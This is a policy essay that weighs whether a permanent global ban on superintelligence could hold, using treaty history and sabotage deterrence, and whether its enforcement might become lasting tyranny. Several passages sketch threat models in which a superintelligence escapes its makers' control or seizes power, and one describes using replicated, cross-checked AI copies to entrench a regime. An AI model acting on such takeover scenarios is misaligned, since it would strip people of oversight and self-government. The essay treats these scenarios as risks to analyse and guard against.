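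In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or slow down AI development at any time while safety research advances steadily. When the risk is low, the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study is a race. When it is moderate, racing and restraint are both stable, and when it is high, only restraint is. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Restraint is harder if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a bigger lead before the other responds. It is also harder when safety research is slow. A permanent ban resembles the case where safety research is slowest, because those who wait will never be allowed to build.

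Countries that deal with each other for years can sometimes keep a bargain even in a prisoner's dilemma, by threatening to retaliate later. According to Abraham and colleagues, this works if nobody knows which round of the game will be the last, and fails if everyone does. This favours a ban with no end date. But they note that the first country to build an AI as capable as people ends the game, so a country that cheats and succeeds may never face retaliation.

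It isn't clear which game the leading governments think they are playing. According to the philosophy teacher's essay, Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control over AI in a speech. President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" sounds much more like the last column of the table, although the US and Chinese governments agreed to a dialogue in 2026.

### The bombs that countries didn't build

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is part of the reason. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their nuclear material. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the agency, said in 2004 that by some estimates 40 or more countries knew how to make nuclear weapons. If so, about thirty countries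 could have built them and did not. Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea and Taiwan all explored building nuclear weapons and gave up the idea. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991.

This is good evidence that governments can pass up a powerful weapon for decades. But some of them had a substitute, as South Korea and Taiwan did in American protection when Washington pressed them to stop. Under a ban on superintelligence, no country could offer to use its own superintelligence to protect a nervous ally.

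The treaty has also had failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have the bomb. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In 1994, the United States had considered bombing the country's main nuclear site, but a war could have devastated Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery.

Iraq cheated while remaining in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited the declared parts of the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret nuclear weapons programme, some of it at the same site. Outsiders learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then asked its members for wider powers to look for undeclared sites. The opposite mistake did even more harm in 2003,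 when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes it had already abandoned.

Libya, also a member, bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, two months after Western governments intercepted a ship carrying some of the parts. Eight years later, rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their bombs.

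Nuclear weapons spread slowly, and the world can survive a few failures to stop them. North Korea's bomb protects its government but hasn't let it dominate even its own region. If superintelligence could give one country control of the world, or escape that country's control, a treaty that restrained thirty capable countries and missed one would have failed. The enforcer would also have to act much faster. North Korea took more than three years to test a bomb after withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while a country that expelled inspectors from a large data centre could finish a forbidden training run in days or weeks.

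### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union was already expanding its germ weapons programme when the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, even though it was one of the three governments that looked after the treaty's official text. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

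The Biological Weapons Convention has no routine inspections. Members spent several years negotiating a system for checking compliance, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch cheats and feared that they would expose trade secrets. Carlsmith sees a parallel with secret research into better AI methods, which is much harder for a rival to detect than a data centre.

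The Soviet Union got little from its germ weapons, so seventeen years of cheating didn't change the balance of power. The same amount of undetected work on superintelligence could easily be decisive. At first, inspectors could see more of an AI project than of a germ weapons program, since it would need thousands of chips. But as training came to need fewer chips, a ban that began with something like nuclear inspections would depend more on trust, as the germ weapons treaty does. Its members would then have to be even more confident that nobody wanted to cheat.

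### Deterrence by sabotage

Even without a treaty, governments might stop one another from building superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin by secretly spoiling training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. To make this safer, the three also recommend that countries explain in advance how they might escalate, reveal more about their data centres and build them far from cities.

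The threat of sabotage doesn't depend on a rival's fear of extinction, so it could restrain the leader in the last column of the table. Suppose a failed defection leaves that leader with a payoff of 60, because the country has lost a data centre and made an enemy. Racing against a rival that holds back is then a bad bet if sabotage works about three times in four.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents that include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Their record is mixed. North Korea built a bomb anyway, and Iran kept enriching uranium for years after the Stuxnet attack became public in 2010. According to the same paper, the threat would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it.

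The hardest part may be seeing enough of a rival's project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not have retaliation at its core. It has to stop a project before it produces superintelligence, because if the superintelligence obeyed its makers, it might be too late for anyone to respond. A government would therefore have to judge when a rival was getting close, and it might strike too late or attack a harmless project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* likewise says the scheme assumes there is a level of progress that rivals can detect and at which stopping a project would prevent superintelligence.

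Sabotage may also stop working. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat deterrence as a promising alternative to a race. But they warn that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, countries could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Carlsmith also worries that countries could develop good defences. He suggests that a treaty could have members build approved data centres where others could easily destroy them, so that each country knew it could stop the others if the agreement broke down. But it would be hard to persuade a government to leave its most valuable computers exposed to a rival's missiles for ever.

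Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think confrontations over AI could be more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because governments would understand the rules much less clearly. A permanent ban would keep exposing the world to this danger. If there were one serious confrontation every ten years, and each had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of one within a century would be about 40%.

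*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM in AI Frontiers, replies that building superintelligence creates these tensions whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. This is a fair point, since a government that thought its rival was about to gain permanent control of the world might attack anyway. Agreed warnings and limits could make that attack less likely, which is a good reason to prefer organised deterrence to an uncontrolled race. It's a weaker reason to rely on deterrence for centuries, because both sides would have to avoid a fatal mistake in every crisis.

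### How reliable a ban would have to be

If the chance of failure is the same every year,

chance of lasting n years = (1 − yearly chance of failure)^n

The table shows how low the yearly chance has to be.

| Length of ban | For an even chance of lasting | For a 90% chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 100 years | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 years | 0.07% | 0.01% |

These limits apply to all countries combined. If ten countries could each break the ban independently, each one's yearly chance of doing so would have to be below about 0.07% for the ban to have even odds of lasting a century. Falling training costs would make this harder, because more countries could then break the ban.

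Arms treaties have not been very reliable. The United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences after about thirty years, and the 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles collapsed in 2019, after 31 years. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention are still in force. Two failures in the five treaties' combined total of about 231 years is a failure rate of 0.9% a year. At that rate, a treaty would have a 42% chance of surviving for a century.

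A treaty can survive while members break it. If we count the Biological Weapons Convention as having failed at once, because of the Soviet programme, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as having failed when North Korea left, the yearly failure rate rises to about 2.5% and the chance of lasting a century falls to 8%. Five treaties are far too few for a good estimate, and a different choice of treaties would change it. Fear might also make members of a superintelligence ban more careful. Still, the ban's yearly failure rate would have to be several times lower than this for it to have even odds of lasting a hundred years, and dozens of times lower for a thousand.

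Very few agreements last many centuries. England and Portugal signed an alliance in 1386 that is still formally in force, but neither country gives up much to keep it. States tend not to last that long either. The Soviet Union survived for 69 years, the Ming dynasty for 276 and the Republic of Venice for roughly 1,100. A new state can take over an old one's promises, as Russia did with Soviet arms treaties in 1991. A thousand-year ban would need this to happen many times, including after revolutions whose leaders were hostile to the old government's agreements.

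The yearly risk probably wouldn't stay constant. It might fall as governments built institutions and habits around the ban, or rise as training got cheaper.

### New leaders and fading fear

Over a century the United States would have 25 presidential terms. Even if every other country kept to the ban, the chance of a president abandoning it would have to stay below 2.7% per term for the ban to have an even chance of lasting the century. Recent presidents have abandoned international agreements much more often than that. The United States agreed to limits on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015 and left the deal in 2018. It left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. China changes leaders less often, but outsiders may have little idea what a new leader intends.

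A country can also leave a ban because it feels less safe. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving the treaty against landmines. They had accepted the ban when they felt fairly secure, and changed their minds after Russia invaded Ukraine. Landmines are useful but hardly decisive, so a country that expected to lose a war would be far more tempted by superintelligence. It might accept a 50% risk of extinction if it thought it was otherwise certain to be destroyed.

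Roussel and colleagues think that fear of AI is moving governments towards a moratorium. They cite opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, and President Biden's order that year requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Their evidence is real, but Biden's order also shows how quickly policy can change, since Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

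In the payoff table, a ban is stable as long as both leaders think the risk is high. If one of them starts to think the risk is low, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A successful ban would tend to lead to that belief, since every year without a disaster could look like evidence that the fear had been exaggerated. A small accident might revive the fear, but an enforcer can hardly cause one on purpose, and a large accident could destroy what the ban was protecting.

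### If the ban collapses after many years

If a ban had a 0.7% chance of failing each year, it would last about 140 years on average and have only about a one in a thousand chance of lasting a thousand years. Such a ban is best thought of as a long delay, and whether it is worse than no ban depends partly on what the world is like when it fails.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if people build superintelligence now, but 90% if they build it after a ban collapses. Over the first century, the ban would reduce the risk from 50% to about 45%, because it has an even chance of lasting that long. Over a thousand years, the risk would approach 90%. The ban would eventually make extinction more likely, but several generations would have lived out their lives first. Someone who cares mostly about those generations could reasonably support the ban, but supporting it for the sake of humanity's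 distant future would require believing that the eventual risk would be less than 50%.

It could be higher, because the first project to break a ban would probably be secret, so outsiders couldn't check its work, and its leaders would have to hurry before anyone stopped them. Carlsmith also worries that a sudden jump in AI's abilities after a long halt could harm a society that hadn't had time to adapt. He thinks countries that couldn't check one another's research might defect by continuing it in secret, each assuming that the others were doing the same. The treaty could then last for decades while its members prepared for it to end.

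A late collapse of the ban could also be less dangerous than a race now. If governments had dismantled the chip factories, a country that left the ban would have to rebuild its own, which would give others time to respond. People might also have become better at cooperating, or learned how to make AI safe, though they would learn this only if somebody kept working on it. Unlike a temporary halt, a ban that everyone believes is permanent gives researchers very little reason to continue. Governments could pay for safety research as insurance against the ban failing, but they would then be training some of the people best able to break it.

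## Whether the enforcing authority would become a lasting tyranny

If a ban did hold for centuries, one reason might be that nobody could resist the people enforcing it. Critics fear stable totalitarianism, meaning total political control that lasts for centuries or longer because nothing can remove it. A ban would lead to this only if enforcement grew into totalitarian rule, and if that rule then survived everything that has brought down such governments in the past:

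chance of lasting tyranny = chance that enforcement becomes totalitarian × chance that the regime then lasts

If the enforcing authority had a 20% chance of becoming a tyranny, for example, and that tyranny had a 10% chance of lasting, the chance of a lasting tyranny would be 2%. People who warn about tyranny often argue carefully that governments abuse their powers, then assume that the abuse would last. Historians have plenty of evidence of the abuse. But no totalitarian government has lasted even a century, so estimates of whether one could last a thousand years are mostly guesswork.

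### How enforcement could spread

After the September 11 attacks, the Patriot Act made it easier for American police to search a home and tell the owner later. In the 2013 fiscal year, investigators made about 11,000 requests under this power. Only 51 were in terrorism cases, and more than 9,000 were in drug cases. This was legal because Congress hadn't limited the power to terrorism cases.

Some other surveillance in those years was illegal. The National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls for years before the public found out in 2013, and an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the Patriot Act did not authorise it. Court documents released in 2023 showed that the FBI had wrongly searched a foreign-intelligence database more than 278,000 times. It had looked up 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and people arrested at protests over the police killing of George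 Floyd.

None of this turned the United States into a police state. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, and the FBI's searches for information about Americans fell by more than 90% between 2021 and 2022, after it tightened its rules. So the American record is much stronger evidence that powers spread beyond their purpose than that they end in tyranny. Inspectors enforcing an AI ban would read researchers' code and perhaps monitor their work computers, and police investigating ordinary crimes would probably ask to see what the inspectors found.

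A faction could also take over an enforcement body and use it against opponents. *Stable totalitarianism*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that a totalitarian group could gain global control without force by capturing a powerful international institution, much as such groups have taken over democratic countries. Nobody has done this, but governments have misused weaker institutions. In November 2018 Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer with refugee status in Australia, because Interpol had circulated a notice at Bahrain's request. The notice broke Interpol's own rules and was soon withdrawn, but Thailand held him for more than two months. Under an AI treaty, a government could accuse an exiled programmer of forbidden research and request an arrest, and other members would find the request harder to ignore if they thought such research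 could kill everyone.

Governments may also keep emergency powers long after the emergency ends. Egypt was under emergency law from 1981, when assassins killed President Sadat, until 2012. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This may be partly because countries declare emergencies when they are already in trouble, or because a leader who wants to weaken the courts declares one for that purpose. Some emergencies end well. In India, Indira Gandhi jailed her opponents and censored the press from 1975, but she called an election in 1977, lost it and left office.

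A small yearly effect matters more if the emergency never ends. Suppose a democracy normally has a 4% chance of eroding in any year, and a state of emergency raises this by three quarters, to 7%. Over 25 years, its chance of avoiding any erosion falls from 36% to 16%. A permanent ban wouldn't require a formal state of emergency, but governments would justify the ban by pointing to a permanent danger.

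Harsh enforcement might also create more people to police. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that even well-meant surveillance can radicalise people and enlarge the group willing to destroy civilisation. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence about how real people behave, but the worry is especially relevant to an AI ban because someone who wanted to overthrow the enforcers might see a superintelligence as the best weapon.

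### Inspectors who can't arrest anyone

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspect nuclear and chemical sites around the world, and neither has shown any sign of trying to govern anyone. The IAEA has existed since 1957 and has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year. The OPCW began work in 1997, has around 500 staff, and by July 2023 had confirmed the destruction of all declared chemical weapons, more than 72,000 tonnes. Both organisations depend on governments for money, have no police or soldiers, and can do little more than report the violations they find.

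In practice, powerful states have interfered with inspection agencies. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the chemical weapons organisation, and an international tribunal later ruled his dismissal unlawful. During the 1990s, American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying on Saddam Hussein's government. If a treaty agency for AI were used for oppression, one of its leading member states would probably be responsible.

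These organisations are encouraging precedents for a ban that covers only large data centres. They are much less useful as precedents for one that has to cover small computers, because few private citizens own uranium or nerve gas. The IAEA never had to decide how to inspect large numbers of private homes. That job would fall to national police, and some governments are already very repressive. A government that already reads its citizens' messages would gain an excuse from the ban but not much new power. The ban would change more in a democracy, where police would gain powers they don't have now.

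### Why earlier tyrannies ended

According to 80,000 Hours, war, resistance and failed successions have brought totalitarian governments down. The Allies defeated Nazi Germany twelve years after the Nazis took power. The Soviet and Chinese governments became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors had different goals.

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considers whether a future totalitarian regime could avoid the fates of earlier ones. He thinks succession matters most. A regime needs new leaders who believe in it as firmly as the old ones did, but competition with freer countries makes such people hard to find, as he wrote in a preview for Econlib (2005). A closed country falls behind its rivals. To keep up, it has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, and some of them come home doubting the system. If no freer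 countries were left, the regime could stagnate without anyone noticing, because its officials would have nothing to compare it with.

Rival countries also give people somewhere to go. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans left through it, and the East German government fell within months. Under a treaty between independent states, no country would let a researcher build superintelligence, but people persecuted for their politics could still flee abroad. Under a world government, they would have no other country to flee to.

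Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He also estimated how that probability would change under certain conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap and accurate, and parents control it | 3% |
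| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

He describes these figures as guesses, but they show how much his fear depends on world government, since having one country instead of many raises his estimate 250-fold. They also imply that he gave a single world government at most a 20% chance, because he put the risk at 25% under such a government and 5% overall.

Caplan's 5% is not an estimate of the risk from enforcing a ban, though opponents of a ban sometimes quote it as one. A treaty that left nearly 200 countries independent would be closer to his 0.1% case than to his 25% case. But independence comes in degrees. A country that faces bombing if it builds the wrong data centre is less independent than before, and it would be even less independent if foreign inspectors could search its homes.

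In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan quotes his chapter's argument that people who want the world to unite against some catastrophe, as supporters of a ban do, should consider whether "unification itself is the greater threat". He thinks governments have usually done more harm by attacking problems too forcefully than by doing too little. But the scenario that frightens him begins with "overblown doomsday worries", and he says he has never lost a night's sleep over it. In the same post, he dismisses AI, along with most other catastrophes, as no more dangerous to him than flying. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing extinction could accept his 5% estimate and still consider the ban the smaller danger.

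80,000 Hours estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism in roughly the next century at below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. It assumes that even if permanent rule becomes technically possible and a dictator tries to achieve it, the attempt has only a 5% chance of success, partly because so many people would resist. The organization is very unsure of these numbers and, like Caplan, doesn't estimate how a ban on superintelligence would change the risk.

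### A dark age or the end of the story

How bad a tyranny would be for humanity's future depends on what happens after it. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it destroys nearly all of humanity's long-term potential, even if it doesn't last forever. But if a tyranny fell and people could still achieve everything they might have achieved before it, he would call it a dark age. A police state that collapsed after 200 years could ruin billions of lives without being an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense.

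Ord sorts lasting dystopias into three types by who wants them, and a ban could produce any of them. One type is the enforced dystopia, in which a small group imposes its will on everyone else. This is what most people mean by tyranny. Another is the undesired dystopia, in which hardly anyone likes the system but people can't coordinate to change it. Even without a dictator, governments enforcing a ban might all come to hate the surveillance and still keep it, since each would worry that a rival would build superintelligence as soon as the monitoring stopped.

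In a desired dystopia, people are content with a world that falls far short of what they could have had. One of Ord's examples is a civilisation that gives up all further technological progress and so eventually dies in a natural disaster. A society that bans superintelligence gives up much less, but if it teaches its children for centuries to fear one technology, it might come to fear others too.

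### What advanced AI would do for a dictator

In *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe in detail how a regime could become permanent. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any relevant task at least as well as people can, would let a dominant institution preserve almost any set of values and pursue them competently for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

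The regime would begin by building AI systems that share its goals in detail. It would store many copies in different places, compare them regularly, and replace any that had changed. If each of ten copies independently had a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, the chance of losing all ten that year would be 1 in 100 billion billion. The AI systems would then run the police, the army and the civil service. They wouldn't age or need successors, and if one began to doubt its orders, the others could restart it from an earlier copy.

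This would protect a totalitarian regime from everything that has ended such regimes so far, provided it had no strong rival. Human officials can't provide similar protection. A dictator can choose a loyal heir, but he can't check twenty years later that the heir still believes the same things, or restore him to an earlier version if he doesn't.

80,000 Hours thinks that most, and possibly all, plausible routes to stable totalitarianism use advanced AI, so a regime that truly gave it up might be unable to make itself permanent. The objection that a ban would bring eternal tyranny therefore partly contradicts itself, since the ban would forbid the main thing that could make a tyranny eternal. A regime that kept the AI for itself would also have to make it reliably obedient, which supporters of a ban say nobody knows how to do. If the regime failed, the AI might take power from it and everyone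 else.

This defence of a ban depends on how capable an AI the ban allows. The lock-in that *AGI and Lock-in* describes doesn't require superintelligence, only AI about as capable as people. A law that prohibited superintelligence but allowed human-level AI would therefore leave a dictator with nearly all the capabilities the paper describes. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is considerably safer in this respect, because it is meant to stop development before anyone creates an AGI that could automate AI research.

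AI weaker than superintelligence can still help a police state. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers watching 16 million people. Existing AI systems can transcribe phone calls and search video, so a government could now watch as many people with far fewer staff to keep loyal. But these systems wouldn't stop the people at the top from growing old and quarreling over who came next.

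Caplan also describes methods that need no AI. In an extract from his chapter, published on Econlib, he suggests that a totalitarian government could use genetic testing to defend itself, because genes influence people's political views. Such a regime might keep people with rebellious tendencies out of power, or breed a more obedient population. Thousands of genes each have a tiny effect on personality, so current tests would predict it poorly, but a regime with centuries to improve them might do better. Drugs that greatly extended life would let a dictator postpone the succession.

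Even without such technology, an isolated autocracy can last a long time. The Tokugawa shoguns ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868. From the 1630s they forbade their subjects to leave the country, on pain of death, and allowed very little foreign trade. Their government wasn't totalitarian, but it lasted almost four times as long as the Soviet Union, and it fell only fifteen years after American warships arrived and forced Japan to open its ports. A world government would face no foreign powers that could do the same. Without advanced AI, a tyranny probably couldn't last a million years, but it might still last for centuries.

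### Staying in power in order to enforce the ban

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, argued in 2022 that a global surveillance state like the one Bostrom imagined would increase the risk of catastrophe. AI safety researchers worry that almost any goal gives a powerful AI a reason to seek more power, and Tabarrok applies the same reasoning to governments. To prevent dangerous inventions for centuries, a government must stay in charge for centuries, so he expects it to treat anyone who might replace it as a threat to its mission.

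Tabarrok expects the enforcing authority to suppress harmless technologies too, because new industries create new rich people who then want a share of political power, as merchants did in feudal Europe. He also expects it to want dangerous technologies for itself. It would need superior weapons to bring rebellious countries back under control, and it would need an AI connected to armed police and to cameras everywhere to watch everyone. He thinks such a system would itself be an enormous AI risk.

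He also doubts that the state would remain interested in preventing catastrophe. Most governments could tax pollution, but many subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming instead, because the small groups that benefit lobby harder than the large public that pays. A world government could spread the cost over billions more people, so each of them would have even less reason to object. If a religious or ethnic faction took control, no other government could stop it.

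Tabarrok exaggerates when he says that executing dissenters could easily amount to a global catastrophe in itself. He supposes that at least 15% of people would strongly resent the regime, but even brutal governments rarely kill everyone who resents them. Critics pointed out that surveillance might be needed only while the danger was unusually high. Tabarrok replied that temporary surveillance works only if people can reliably take the powers back afterwards. His reply is strongest against a permanent ban, because the ban's supporters can't promise that the surveillance will ever become unnecessary.

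Tabarrok accepts that limited international policing of particular technologies, as with nuclear weapons, could reduce the worst risks without creating an overbearing global state. His argument is therefore a weak objection to inspecting large data centres. It becomes relevant if training gets so cheap that inspectors have to look beyond them.

An expert on AI computing who helped advise the US government on chip export controls thinks severe controls on the world's chips could themselves lead to permanent authoritarian rule, because whoever ran them would control such an important resource. He considers this risk probably greater than the one the controls are meant to reduce. He rejects the comparison with uranium, because inspectors can make sure that uranium goes only into power stations without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and after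 months of searching he found no technical way to block only the most dangerous uses while preserving other users' privacy. He still supports some export controls and checks on who buys chips.

His objection is only partly right about the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. Slowing the connections between chips would stop large-scale training without revealing what anyone asks a chatbot, although inspectors would still see the code and data for medium-sized training runs. Once every large group of AI chips sat in a registered building, a government could also threaten to cut off a company or newspaper's access to the chips it relied on, even without reading any of its data.

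### MIRI's reply

Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept that someone could abuse their proposed treaty's controls on chips, training and researchers, but they consider the present course more dangerous. They say that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight and few ways to stop them from making their power permanent.

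This reply's main strength is its comparison of how easily people could undo each outcome. A parliament can cut an inspectorate's budget, but nobody could vote out a ruler whose superintelligence ran the army and the economy. That ruler would also have ways to stay in power permanently that a regime without advanced AI would lack.

But the comparison depends on a chance that Scher and colleagues consider low. The owners can become dictators only if the superintelligence obeys them:

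chance of tyranny from building = chance that people can control the superintelligence × chance that its controllers take lasting power

Suppose that people who controlled a superintelligence would take lasting power 30% of the time. If people have a 10% chance of controlling it, building it carries a 3% risk of permanent human tyranny. If they have an 80% chance, the risk is 24%. Both figures are higher than the 2% risk from the ban in the example at the start. But if a regime that grew out of the ban had an even chance of lasting, the ban's risk would be 10%, which is higher than the 3% risk from building superintelligence when control is unlikely.

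MIRI's reply is therefore most persuasive to people who are optimistic about controlling AI, who are also the least likely to want a ban. Someone as pessimistic as MIRI should mainly fear extinction, and has good reason to accept some extra risk of tyranny to avoid it. That is a better argument for the treaty than the comparison of authoritarian risks.

The figure of one to ten people is also a worst case. Power might be less concentrated if several companies reached superintelligence at about the same time, or if governments had already imposed strong oversight. The treaty would also concentrate power, since its council would at first have only two governments. Scher and colleagues prefer few decision-makers because a small group can change the rules quickly. They point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear publications. This shows that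 a country can use such powers and remain a democracy, but the same surveillance led to the abuses described above.

The comparison becomes less favourable to a ban as the ban gets longer. A temporary halt exposes people to the risk of abuse for a few decades while they design better institutions, whereas a permanent ban exposes them to it indefinitely. If enforcement had a 0.05% chance each year of turning into totalitarian rule, the cumulative chance would be about 5% after a century and 39% after a thousand years. If the ban eventually failed, the world would also face the concentration of power it had postponed.

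### What the safeguards would cost

Scher and colleagues mention three safeguards for enforcement inside each country: transparency, shared control, and narrow limits on what the authorities may do. They don't work out the drawbacks of each.

A narrow law could let inspectors examine chips and training runs but forbid them to pass anything they learned to the police for other purposes. Inspectors who found evidence of tax fraud would have to ignore it, which voters might not like. The law could also forbid inspections of any group of chips below the treaty's limit of 16 H100s, so that no home could be searched. But this safeguard would limit how long the ban could last. On the illustrative figures used earlier, a firm with 16 chips could train a superintelligence after 9 years if training methods kept improving threefold each year. Lawmakers would have to decide in advance to let the ban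 fail rather than search homes, and their successors would have to keep to that decision when they were frightened.

Shared control means that several bodies must agree before anyone uses a dangerous power. Suppose each body approves 90% of justified searches and 20% of unjustified ones. If three bodies decide independently, 73% of justified searches go ahead and fewer than 1% of unjustified ones do. With five bodies, only 59% of justified searches go ahead. This protects the public well from unjustified searches but lets many violators escape. The bodies may not be independent, since one party could appoint all of them, or they could get used to approving requests. Between 1979 and 2012, the secret American court that authorises intelligence surveillance approved more than 33,000 applications and refused 11, though it made officials revise some of them first.

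Requiring several committees to agree would also delay enforcement. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach the treaty's limit in 28 hours, possibly before three committees had met. A treaty could reduce the delay by letting any one committee order machines switched off at once, while requiring all of them to agree before anyone searched a home or arrested a researcher. A mistaken shutdown would cost money, but the owners could get their machines back.

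Transparency makes abuse harder to hide. American judges and some members of Congress knew about the NSA's phone-records programme for years, but it ended only after Edward Snowden told the public. An AI inspectorate could publish every search it made and every complaint against it. But publishing too much would show violators how it finds hidden chips, and its descriptions of forbidden methods could teach people to use them. It could protect its methods by withholding most records for ten years, but citizens would then learn about abuses long after the officials responsible had retired.

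80,000 Hours also suggests developing technologies that protect individual freedom, such as better cryptography, though it acknowledges that criminals and hostile states could use them too. Under a ban, strong encryption would protect dissidents from the enforcers, but it would also help people hide a training run spread across many small computers, so the enforcers would be tempted to weaken it.

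Caplan's estimates suggest that the most valuable protection is a world with many independent countries. A treaty could preserve their independence by giving its agency authority only over AI, with no army and no power to tax. Each country would keep its own courts, police and elections, and people could still escape a bad government by moving. But that independence would also let any government expel the inspectors.

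## Who would be exempt, and whether the enforcer would monopolise AI

Advanced AI would be very useful to inspectors looking for hidden AI projects. It could search satellite images, compare millions of shipping records and check a company's code against its declarations. Carlsmith thinks AI could help a good deal with monitoring chips. But if cheats were secretly improving their own AI, the inspectors would want AI at least as good, and they could ask for an exemption from the ban to get it.

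Safety researchers would also ask for exemptions, because they need AI systems to study. Carlsmith hopes that AI will do much of this research, so he wants any halt to leave researchers with fairly capable systems and enough chips to run them in large numbers. Armed forces would want exceptions too, as they have under other treaties. A country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons may still withdraw uranium from routine inspection to fuel a submarine, and Australia and Brazil both plan to operate nuclear-powered submarines. And if the ban is ever to end, somebody has to judge when superintelligence has become safe enough to build.

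Exemptions like these can last a long time. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or gave them up. Since 1984, only one American and one Russian laboratory have officially kept the virus. In 1996, the organisation's members agreed that both should destroy it in 1999, but they have kept postponing this, partly because scientists wanted live virus to test drugs and vaccines.

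A small exemption is less dangerous for a chemical or a virus than for AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each member keep up to a tonne of the deadliest agents for medicine, research and protection, and that stock doesn't grow on its own. An exempt AI laboratory, however, might start with a few hundred chips and a promise to do only safety research, then keep finding better methods while the ban froze everyone else's. If its methods became three times as efficient each year, then after ten years it could do as much with one chip as outsiders could with 59,000 (3^10). Even at 1.3 times a year, one of its chips could do as much as about 14 of theirs.

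### The plan to own every dangerous plant

American officials considered a similar problem in 1946. That March, a State Department committee published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write. The report rejected a ban on nuclear weapons enforced by inspection alone, arguing that a government could too easily divert uranium from a legal power programme. It also argued that good scientists were unlikely to want careers as inspectors, and that less able ones might not recognise a new way of cheating.

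So they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that enriched uranium or made plutonium. Countries could still do safer work under licence, such as operating small research reactors. This would make violations easy to recognise, because any enrichment plant that the authority didn't run would be illegal, whatever its owner said it was for. The authority would also have the sole right to study atomic explosives, so that its scientists would understand what a cheat might try.

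Because a government could seize the plants on its territory, the plan was to spread them among many countries. If one government seized its share, others could seize theirs, and the arms race would restart without any country having a large head start.

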